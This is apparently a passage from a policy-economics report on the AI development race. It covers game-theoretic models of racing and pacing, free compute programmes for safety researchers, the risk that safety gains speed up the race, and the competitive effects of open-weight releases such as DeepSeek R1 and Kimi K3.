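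That condition doesn't guarantee restraint, because a firm may still gain by pulling ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, and that both racing and their pacing strategy are equilibria at intermediate levels. When the hazard is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm whose latest models stay hidden for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

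Under the model's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge and waits. A subsidised laggard could therefore work at full speed without adding danger, since only the leading firm's capability creates a hazard in this model. But the model has only two firms and doesn't allow others to enter, so it cannot show whether pacing would continue with a third.

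Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that a cautious public laboratory would lead its rivals to slow down much. When one of three laboratories cuts its research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A small act of restraint by one laboratory makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with the value each laboratory keeps without winning. The prize must be more than 3 times that value with three laboratories and more than 8 times with four, while a prize of any size is enough with two. Adding competitors therefore makes it harder for any laboratory, including a cautious public one, to slow the others by showing restraint.

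### The danger of a single winner

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. If fewer competitors make a race safer, a single merged laboratory would be safest, since it would have little reason to hurry. But it might also have great power over customers and governments, who could not turn to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note a related warning from critics that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established companies and their rents.

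How serious this danger is depends on whether the leader can stay ahead. RAND, an American research institute, describes this as the question of when an early lead in AGI turns into lasting economic dominance. On one view, rivals can invest and imitate, so leads tend to disappear. Then a single leader is less worrying, but so is an extra competitor, because nobody has to hurry for a lead that won't last. If leads do last, they are worth racing for and the winner is hard to displace. A government then has its strongest reasons both to limit the number of competitors and to avoid ending up with only one.

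A government might try to add competition without speeding up the race by subsidising a developer that stays a year or two behind the leaders. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, a rival that far behind has little or no effect on how fast the leaders go. The subsidised developer could offer customers an alternative and give the government some expertise of its own. But if early leads last, a developer two years behind might never be able to challenge the winner.

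## Does free compute for safety researchers speed up the race?

Free compute for safety researchers could speed up the race, even though it seems to be the safest compute subsidy a government could offer. It adds no competitor and doesn't directly lower any developer's bill. But safety discoveries may also make models more capable, and researchers may use the compute for other work. Developers may also spend less on safety because someone else is paying for it, and they may move faster once their models seem safer.

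### What outside researchers receive

The largest of these programmes is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 to fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The project started with over £15 million, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) listed its compute as £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Anthropic also supplies compute, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million for a first group of 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute expected a second round that summer, but it later closed applications and said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar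 programme in 2026.

Two American non-profits provide compute. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* offers free use of 80 A100s, an older type of Nvidia chip. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, offices and compute in San Francisco and Berlin.

AI companies mostly give credits for their own products. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes free Claude credits for safety research that the company considers a high priority. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers similar credits for its models, with a maximum of $1,000 in earlier rounds, and favours researchers with little money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting open-weight models.

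Very little of this compute could train a competing model. Credits for Claude or OpenAI's models pay for using a finished model, and both companies' terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build a rival. Tinker adapts existing models. Amazon's credits and the clusters can train a model from scratch, but only a small one. At $1.34 to the pound and $2 per chip-hour, £5 million buys about 3.4 million chip-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. An even split among 60 projects would give each one 56,000 chip-hours, or 2 percent of that run. The Center for AI Safety's 80 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would need about ten years for the same run.

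The Alignment Project's whole £27 million, which also pays salaries, equals about half a day of Anthropic's average compute spending in the first nine months of 2026. So if these programmes speed up the race, they must do it through what the researchers discover or how the laboratories respond.

### Discoveries that also make models stronger

The best-known case of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an influential version in 2017. Five years later OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT, whose success drew money and rivals into the industry. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has defended the work, arguing in part that companies would soon have found something similar without it.

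At least one project in the Alignment Project could have a spillover of this kind. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method with more predictable results, which might make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they will also test whether changing part of the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use the change.

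Much of the other funded work has no obvious use for building stronger models. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics, game theory and cryptography among the fields covered. One team of economists is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

In Gan's model, a laboratory that moves one more percentage point of its compute into capability research finishes an 18-month programme about three days sooner. At Anthropic's rate of spending, that percentage point costs $250 million a year, seven times the Alignment Project's total. Ordinary spillover from these programmes would therefore hardly matter if it were proportional to their cost. But a single discovery as useful as learning from human feedback could matter a great deal, and reviewers are unlikely to recognise one in advance.

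### Compute that goes to other work

A researcher could use cloud credits for work the funder never meant to support. Cloud companies can see whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. The Alignment Project's credits cover "training, experimentation, and scaling", and the UK AI Security Institute accepted applications from start-ups as well as universities. A founder could therefore use the credits to learn to train models, then apply that skill to a commercial product.

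The small amounts of compute given to each group limit the damage that misuse can do. Even if every group in the Alignment Project misused its share of Amazon's credits, each would have far too little compute to approach the frontier. If a group used the compute for biology or astronomy instead of safety, the funder would lose the research it paid for, but the race wouldn't speed up. While the supply of chips is fixed, as in the raffle example, such use would even slow the race slightly by making compute more expensive for everyone else.

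*Just Compute*, a proposal on an online forum, treats this effect as a reason to give compute away. A non-profit would raise billions of dollars, buy the most advanced chips and lend them to researchers at universities and charities. The research would be useful in itself, and the frontier laboratories would have fewer chips. One reader asked why the non-profit shouldn't give researchers money instead, which they could spend on any cloud or on something other than compute. The author conceded that running a data centre would probably be too much trouble, but had wanted to take chips that frontier laboratories would otherwise have used. Money spent on an ordinary cloud might only displace that cloud's other customers.

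A charity that buys compute for safety researchers could take chips from frontier developers only until manufacturers made more. Credits from Anthropic or OpenAI divert compute more directly. Anthropic is short of compute, so giving outside researchers time on Claude leaves less for its customers or its own researchers.

### Money that laboratories no longer need to spend

A government grant could pay for research that a laboratory would otherwise have paid for itself, an effect economists call crowding out. The laboratory's own chips are then free for capability work.

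OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which is some evidence against the claim that free compute for safety researchers speeds up the race, because it shows at least one laboratory adding to outside research. The company said it would continue its own safety work and that its gift would not affect which projects the fund chose. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the support "complements our internal alignment work". These assurances do not commit the company to any level of spending on safety.

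Crowding out is more likely where outsiders do the same kind of work as the laboratories. A commenter on the forum post *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off from being considered effective altruism* would give very little charitable money to experiments that need a lot of compute, partly because AI companies already run many of them. Funders can reduce the problem by choosing work that the laboratories neglect. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a separate scheme with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, asks for research that would not happen without its money, but applicants have an incentive to claim this whether or not it is true.

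Even complete crowding out would have little effect at present. If Anthropic's sample week was typical, its safety research uses very roughly $1 billion of compute a year. Suppose a laboratory of that size responded to £27 million of outside research a year by cutting its own safety work by the same amount and spending the money on capability. In Gan's model, the laboratory would finish its 18-month programme less than half a day sooner. The loss of safety work would also be small, but the public would have paid for research that brought no extra safety.

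OpenAI's best-known promise on safety compute shows that a laboratory may not follow its own plans. In July 2023 the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

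Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would soon have amounted to a small share of the company's compute. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has put its computing capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 2 percent of the 2025 capacity. A pledge of a fixed share of each year's compute would have grown with the company.

This episode could either support or weaken the worry about crowding out. A laboratory that gives its safety team only leftover compute may well cut that team's share when outsiders offer to do the work. But if the laboratory wasn't going to provide the compute anyway, outside funding has less to crowd out.

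### Safer models and faster racing

If outside research makes AI safer, developers may respond by going faster, much as a driver with better brakes may brake later. Some funders of this research hope for something close to this. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project, it called trust one of the largest barriers to the adoption of AI and said that solving alignment would remove that barrier. Wider adoption means more revenue, which can pay for more chips.

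Safety concerns already slow some releases. Gan reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed models and limited early access to them so that safety measures could keep pace. Better safety methods would presumably shorten such delays, which would be good if the models were safe but dangerous if the methods only made them look safe.

Gan quantifies the response with a model of three racing laboratories. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, and its productivity is the knowledge added per month of work. Gan varies this productivity while each laboratory devotes a fixed 5 percent of its compute to safety.

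| Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe at unchanged speed | Compute for capability research after laboratories respond | Risk after they respond | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% | No gain |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | No change |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

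In Gan's model, making safety research 1.25 times as productive lowers the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories don't change their speed. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher productivities that Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. The laboratories speed up because less risk remains for another month of delay to remove, but not by enough to cancel the whole reduction.

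The first row shows that less productive safety research can also speed up the race. When a month of delay adds little knowledge, laboratories gain too little from waiting to justify losing ground to rivals, so they put everything they can into capability research. Making safety research less productive would therefore not slow them down.

These percentages depend on Gan's scenario, including its 75 percent starting risk. The model also assumes that laboratories know how productive safety research has become. If they overestimate its productivity, they could speed up more than the improvement justifies, which could raise the risk. The model also holds their safety share fixed, so it can't show the crowding out described above, in which a laboratory cuts its own safety work when outside research improves.

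A 25 percent gain in productivity is also a lot to expect from the current programmes. In Gan's model, a laboratory would have to spend 2.25 times as much compute on safety to learn 25 percent faster. At Anthropic's total spending rate, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to just over 11 percent would cost about $1.6 billion a year. Outside researchers have one advantage, since a good published method can help every laboratory at once.

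### Customers or capability research

Large increases in safety compute would have to come from inside the laboratories. In a companion paper, Gan examines whether laboratories should take this compute from customers or from capability research. The paper considers a single laboratory under a regulator that wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The regulator limits how much service customers may lose, to about two months' worth in the main case, and allows no stage of progress to be delayed by more than 12 months.

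Giving safety researchers free compute doesn't change the pace of research if the compute is taken from customers, but it slows progress if the compute is taken from capability research. Slower progress allows more time for safety work but also prolongs exposure to danger. Gan finds that in the main case the extra time matters more, and that a unit of safety compute removes 25 percent more danger when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers.

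Whether that is worth what customers lose depends on how many of the laboratory's research chips they can use once the period of rapid progress ends and capability research no longer needs them. If customers can use all of those chips, a delay keeps them waiting for a large improvement in service. They then lose 68 percent more when compute is taken from research than when it is taken from them directly, so it is better to take it from customers. If they can use none of the chips, they lose 6 percent less when compute is taken from research, and doing so removes more danger, so some should come from research too.

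The answer changes when the share of all compute that customers would end up with crosses 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the funding threshold. They would have 95 percent in the first case and 45 percent in the second.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If capability research already takes more than 64 percent of a laboratory's compute, cutting it by a percentage point causes so little delay that research should contribute no matter how much compute customers can use later. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of Claude, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

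In Gan's main case, the timing of safety work matters more than the source of its compute. Devoting a steady 14.8 percent of compute to safety, taken from customers, cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the laboratory takes the same amount of service from customers but does most of the safety work early, the risk falls to 51 percent. In a milder scenario that starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The early plan first devotes more than a third of all compute to safety, then returns to 5 percent halfway through the gain in capability. Knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that follows, and diverting compute early takes less from customers because the laboratory then has fewer chips and weaker models.

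Free compute from outside would be a third source of compute, which Gan doesn't model. If it pays for chips that nobody would otherwise have made, it takes nothing away from customers or capability research. His timing result suggests that such help is more valuable now than the same share of compute would be later. But the steady plan would cost about $2.4 billion a year at Anthropic's rate of spending, so today's programmes are too small to replace it.

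Capability spillover, where safety work also advances capability, complicates the regulator's choice more than other kinds of uncertainty. Gan tests fixed plans under 13 assumptions about safety research. In the ten without spillover, a plan chosen in advance does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge, and in the main case its risk is at most 0.15 percentage points higher. With spillover, the difference can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed chips.

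In this exercise, learning which safety projects advance capability is worth more than learning how productive they are. When safety work spills over into capability, progress arrives sooner and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could have demanded more safety work for the same loss of service. But the paper models a single laboratory with no rivals that react, so it leaves out the main reason to fear spillover in a race.

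### How much safety does compute buy?

These results assume a particular formula for how compute produces safety knowledge. Gan supposes that half of what a laboratory normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from watching their products in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute used for it. Doubling safety compute therefore speeds up learning by about a fifth. Gan chose this formula for illustration and did not estimate it from data.

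Funders can mostly count only activity. The Center for AI Safety's cluster, for instance, has reportedly supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers. That is a lot for 80 chips, but it doesn't measure how much safer any model became or how many of the papers would have appeared anyway.

The commenter who opposed funding large experiments also doubts that they address the fundamental problem. In that view, a system might suddenly become much more capable, and experiments on today's models would reveal little about it. Someone who accepts this should prefer to fund theory, which needs little compute. Another point in the same discussion is that a safety researcher's time usually costs far more than $10,000, so a project worth doing at all is probably still worth doing if it also needs $10,000 of compute. On that reasoning, small credits are useful because they keep researchers from waiting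 for compute that costs much less than their time.

AI systems that do safety research would change this balance. OpenAI's 2023 team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one and then run it on a lot of compute. If such systems work well, compute can replace scarce researchers. In Gan's formula, if all safety learning depended on compute, doubling compute would speed up that learning by 41 percent instead of about 21 percent.

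Automating AI research would also make credits for finished models riskier to give out. Today a few thousand dollars of Claude credits mostly pays for tests of Claude. If Claude could do the work of a competent AI researcher, users could spend the same credits on developing a better training method as easily as on a better safety test. Spillover and diversion would then depend less on how many chips a programme provides and more on what its users ask the models to do.

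### Who should get access?

A funder has to prevent harm, which happens when someone uses the compute for dangerous work or to help a competitor catch up. It also has to prevent dilution, which happens when the compute goes to harmless projects that do nothing for safety.

| Access rule | Harm | Dilution | Other drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of each project | Low if reviewers understand the work | Low | Slow, and may reject unusual ideas |
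| Cap on the amount | Low unless users pool their shares | High | Too little for large experiments |
| Limit by type of work | Depends on how well users describe their work | Moderate | Spillover still gets through |
| Commons with no judgement of merit | High without a cap | High | Funders may lose interest |

The Alignment Project reviews each project. It received more than 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and chose 60. Expert reviewers and a board assessed the full proposals, and staff helped applicants improve their plans and budgets. This review is a thorough way to exclude dangerous or irrelevant work, but more than nine in ten applicants wrote a proposal and received nothing.

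*What research commons can learn from UBI*, a forum essay, proposes doing without such judgements. It would give a defined community of safety researchers compute, data and models without asking for proposals, much as universal basic income (UBI) gives everyone a regular payment whether or not they need or deserve it. The essay cites a 2018 survey in which lead researchers spent 16 percent of their time preparing proposals and another 6.3 percent on related administration. It also argues that committees can't know what each researcher knows, and that a programme with many users has more people to defend it when budgets shrink.

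A reader objected that almost all the resources would go to projects the funder wouldn't approve of. The author partly agreed and proposed limiting how much compute each person could receive, which would make serious harm difficult, and restricting it to certain types of work, so that less would go to unrelated projects. The author still didn't want anyone to judge the projects' merit, hoping to attract people who would never apply for a grant.

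The limit on each recipient would have to be low. If the Alignment Project had divided its £5 million of Amazon credits equally among 800 applicants, each would have received £6,250, or about 4,200 chip-hours. That could pay for many small experiments on existing models, but not for building a frontier model. But 60 people who pooled their shares would have about 250,000 chip-hours, so the limit works only if the funder can tell when recipients are acting together.

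Suppose a funder has $10 million for compute. If it spends $1 million on reviewing applications and 90 percent of the rest goes to real safety research, that research gets $8.1 million. A commons with no review costs might give only 30 percent of its compute to safety research, or $3 million. The commons would be the better choice only if each dollar of its safety research achieved more than 2.7 times as much, perhaps because it attracted ideas that reviewers would have rejected. The $8.1 million doesn't account for the time that unsuccessful applicants lost, which could narrow the gap considerably.

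Free compute spent on work unrelated to safety affects the race much less than free compute spent on advancing AI capabilities. A student who uses free chip-hours for weather forecasting wastes a safety funder's money but doesn't help anyone overtake OpenAI. A funder could therefore grant small requests freely and review only large ones and any project that aims to make training faster or cheaper.

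## Do open-weight releases intensify the race or calm it?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives away the result of a training run. Nobody reviews applications or limits the amount, and the recipients can include safety researchers, start-ups, foreign governments and the developer's own rivals. A free model makes it cheaper to compete, which should bring more developers into the race. It also makes winning less profitable, because customers won't pay as much for a model when a free one is nearly as good. The dispute is largely about which effect is bigger.

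### What a free model saves

DeepSeek's R1 gives a rough idea of the saving. DeepSeek built it on V3, whose final training run cost $5.6 million. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, puts the compute for the later training that taught R1 to reason at about $294,000. DeepSeek published the weights of both models, so a laboratory could download V3 and repeat only the later training for about 5 percent of the combined cost. The laboratory would also avoid the cost of the research behind V3's final run, so the full saving is larger. DeepSeek reported most of these figures itself, and some analysts doubt them.

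Only someone who would otherwise have trained a similar model saves this much. A law firm that would have rented a closed model, for example, saves just the difference in running costs.

The saving is small compared with what a frontier developer spends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. At the efficiency and chip price that DeepSeek reported for V3, this would cost about $10 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute every three and a half hours in the first nine months of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training took 11 times as many calculations for OpenAI's GPT-5 as for Kimi K2.5, and 86 times as many for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both estimates speculative.

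An open-weight release doesn't include the compute to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Processing users' text takes more memory. Moonshot itself had too little compute to serve everyone who wanted to subscribe, and Taboga recounts that it stopped taking new subscribers within days of the launch.

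Anyone can adapt open weights cheaply, but building a better base model means paying for a new training run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also points out that developers who call a model open often withhold the training data and code. A release can therefore bring a newcomer close to the current frontier but can't keep it there as the frontier advances.

### Cheaper entry and a smaller prize

The raffle with free entry shows how the two effects combine. In the original example, the prize was 100, entry cost 4, and five rivals together spent 80 on compute. Suppose someone now publishes a good model, which lets newcomers skip most of the early work and cuts the entry cost to 0.5. If the free model also halves the prize, there is room for √(50/0.5) = 10 rivals, who together spend 50 × 9/10 = 45 on compute. The number of rivals doubles, but total compute spending falls by almost half.

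The result changes if the free model barely affects the prize, perhaps because customers still insist on the very best system.

| | Prize | Entry cost | Rivals | Total compute | Compute per rival | Total entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 100 | 4 | 5 | 80 | 16 | 20 |
| Release halves the prize | 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 45 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Release barely affects the prize | 98 | 0.5 | 14 | 91 | 6.5 | 7 |

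When entry costs this little, total spending on compute rises if the prize shrinks by less than about 13 percent and falls if it shrinks by more. Even in the last row, each rival buys less compute than before, so the race has more competitors with smaller models.

Unlike a government grant towards the cost of entry, an open release removes duplicated work, because copying a file costs almost nothing. In the earlier example, a grant pushed total spending above the prize because somebody still had to pay for every newcomer's early work. In each row of the table, compute and entry costs add up to exactly the prize. Open weights can therefore bring in more rivals without pushing total spending above the prize, at least if we ignore what the publisher spent on the original model.

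The raffle happens only once, though, whereas an AI leader can win back its customers with a better model. If rivals copy each model within a few months, the leader may release the next one sooner. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found something like this in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), a study of British companies. Patenting rose with competition up to a point, then fell. They attributed the rise to companies that were level with their rivals and innovated to get ahead, and the fall to laggards that no longer found it worthwhile to catch up.

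### If every laboratory published at once

In an extreme case of Gan's model, openness calms the race almost completely. Every laboratory publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them, so they all work from one shared frontier. Under Proposition 3, the laboratories then choose the same slow pace they would choose together under a common rule.

Let z be the average share of compute that N laboratories put into this shared research. All of them finish after T(z) months and face a total hazard of H(z), so each expects a payoff of

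e^(−H(z) − rT(z)) × (B + Π/N),

where r is the discount rate, B is what a laboratory keeps without winning and Π is the prize. Every laboratory has the same chance of winning, 1/N, whatever it does, because its discoveries speed up its rivals as much as itself. The second bracket is therefore a constant. All a laboratory can do is make H(z) + rT(z) as small as possible, which is also what the industry as a whole would want.

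A shared frontier removes two reasons to hurry. First, no laboratory can get ahead, so speed doesn't win the prize. Second, with three separate frontiers, a laboratory that speeds up gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the added danger. On a shared frontier, its research moves the common finishing date by only a third as much, so its benefit also falls to a third, in line with the share of the danger it counts.

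| Three laboratories in Gan's model | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Separate frontiers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Full and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Like Gan's other figures, these depend on his scenario. He also assumes that research has no drawback for a laboratory except through its effect on the common date and the hazard. If research were also expensive, each laboratory would be tempted to leave it to the others, and progress might be slower still.

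Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal, one of which is delay. In his calibration, κ is 0.075 a month, so a four-month lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Against two rivals who are level with each other, that lead raises its chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent, and a one-year lead would raise it to 55 percent. If laboratories published everything after four months, none could lead by more than that, but each extra month up to the limit would still improve a laboratory's odds by the same factor as before.

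Laboratories can also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up that research. Outsiders would find this hard to police, since they can't easily see what a laboratory withholds. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect that Gan leaves out. A foreign laboratory could use everyone else's findings and publish none of its own.

Current practice is further from the ideal than these limits suggest, because Gan's result depends on the leaders publishing what they learn. Today the leaders mostly keep their best work secret, and the developers who publish weights are a few months behind them. Those releases do little to stop one leader from getting ahead of another. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is public, the leader's care depends on its gap over the second team. Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index at its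 release, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it did not change the gap between the top two. An open model that took second place could make the leader less careful, even though full publication by everyone would remove the reason to hurry. Partial openness could therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness, although no one seems to have modelled all three together.

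### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points, so open models had fallen slightly further behind.

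Such a figure is rough. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But Epoch AI's margin of error for the Kimi model runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the 1.9-point gap between the two scores.

How far open-weight models lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says the gap on Epoch AI's index has mostly stayed between 3 and 7 months since R1. It also warns that such comparisons give every model the same simple tools, while developers train their models to work inside elaborate coding products.

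Open developers have stayed this close to the leaders with perhaps a tenth of their training compute or less. They may be training more efficiently, copying the leaders' models, or both. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their models. No court has ruled on the claim, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3.

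A model trained to copy another's answers learns what the original does when things go well but not how it recovers from mistakes. If the copy strays from the original's path at 1 percent of steps, it will stray at least once in 63 percent of 100-step tasks, and it may not recover. This would help explain why leading developers can still charge more for long, complicated work. They also protect their lead by hiding the intermediate reasoning that would be most useful to an imitator. This secrecy may make restraint harder to sustain, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

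### Why developers open and close their models

Openness is partly a response to competition. Xu and colleagues analyse it with the same model they use for subsidies. When a customer learns little from using the established developer's model, the developer expects to lose that customer anyway, so it publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. When the customer learns somewhat more, keeping them becomes worthwhile, and the developer publishes much less to make switching harder. When the customer learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to build up the customer's experience and can be fairly open again.

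In one numerical example from Xu and colleagues, their formulas imply that openness drops from its maximum of 1.5 to about 0.3 when the developer starts defending its customer. Openness then rises slowly to 0.4 as learning strengthens, and jumps to 1.1 when the developer cuts its fee. A developer can therefore become more closed as its hold on customers grows, and later more open.

In an extension of the model where the newcomer must pay a fixed cost to enter, an entry subsidy can lead the established developer to publish less without bringing in a rival. In the same example, the developer publishes everything if the entry cost is above about 7, because the newcomer would stay out anyway. If the cost is between 2.8 and 7, it publishes just little enough to make entry unprofitable. Suppose the cost is 8 and a government pays 3 of it. The developer then cuts its openness from 1.5 to about 0.8,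 and the newcomer still stays out. A subsidy large enough to push the cost below 2.8 would prevent this response, though the developer could still keep the newcomer out with a low fee if learning was strong.

A government can't necessarily solve the problem by requiring openness. If learning is strong enough, a developer that must publish everything gives up on keeping its customer and raises its fee, which can leave society worse off. This danger can disappear if customers can take much of their experience with them to another model. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the models fixed, so their results don't directly show how openness affects the speed of the race or its hazards.

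Some developers have changed their approach to releasing weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without them. OpenAI did roughly the opposite in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss while keeping its best models closed.

Releasing open weights can make commercial sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere, because it gains when a rival's main product becomes cheap. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), OpenAI treats having the leading model as its business goal, while Meta may see advanced AI as a tool for other goals. Openness also lets a company set standards, so that outside developers build things that fit its systems. Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, publishes models too. Taboga compares this with the 1990s and after, when free software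 cut the price of one layer of computing and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon later made money from the layers around it.

If Taboga is right, open weights shift profits from AI more than they reduce them. Cloud companies and chipmakers may gain what sellers of models lose. Since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in frontier laboratories, some of that money could go back into funding the race.

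### What happened after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. Investors apparently reasoned that if a good model cost little to train, developers would need fewer chips.

So far the opposite has happened. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga attributes this to people using AI much more as models became cheaper, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. But this growth doesn't show that R1 raised spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, in line with its earlier projection. Any effect R1 had on that trend is hard to see.

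On 27 January Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1, welcomed the competition and wrote that his company would bring some releases forward. A few days later he said that OpenAI needed a different approach to open source. These remarks connect OpenAI's plans to R1, which makes them better evidence of a response than release dates alone, though a chief executive has reasons to sound energetic when a competitor is in the news.

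Events that followed DeepSeek's release of R1 were not necessarily responses to it. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1 but had announced it in December. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project became public the day after R1's release, far too soon to be a response. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 percent in June 2025, but prices had been falling steeply before DeepSeek was widely known outside the industry. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2023, while the stronger GPT-4o cost $10 by late 2024.

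Usage data suggest that R1 took little business from the leaders at first. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, the closed models of four leading American developers handled 64 percent of tokens in the week of R1's release and 62 percent a year later. Their share then fell to 23 percent by July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the timing of the drop fits their view.

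Even that drop exaggerates the leaders' loss. The total number of tokens grew so fast that weekly usage of their models on OpenRouter rose almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens. Closed models also cost more, averaging $1.86 per million tokens against $0.23 for open ones in a mid-2025 study of OpenRouter. If those prices still held, the leaders' 23 percent of the tokens would bring in about 70 percent of the money. Prices have changed since then, and OpenRouter's users switch models more easily than most companies do. Still, the leaders' prize seems to have grown despite competition from free models. It might have grown more without them, so we can't tell which row of the raffle table applies.

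The evidence that open weights encourage entry is more direct. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites findings that, since 2023, the number of developers releasing open models has grown faster than the number releasing closed ones. In one marketplace, the market shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that they compete for the same customers. But few of these newcomers are frontier developers. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 150,000 published adaptations, and almost none of their makers could be trying to overtake OpenAI.

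### What happened after Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights. K3 came close to the best closed models, as DeepSeek's R1 had, but it wasn't cheap.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $15 |
| Price of an OpenAI rival | $60 (o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Nasdaq 100 share index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
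| Nvidia shares | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Shares of Zhipu AI, a Chinese open-weight developer | No figure | −35.1% |

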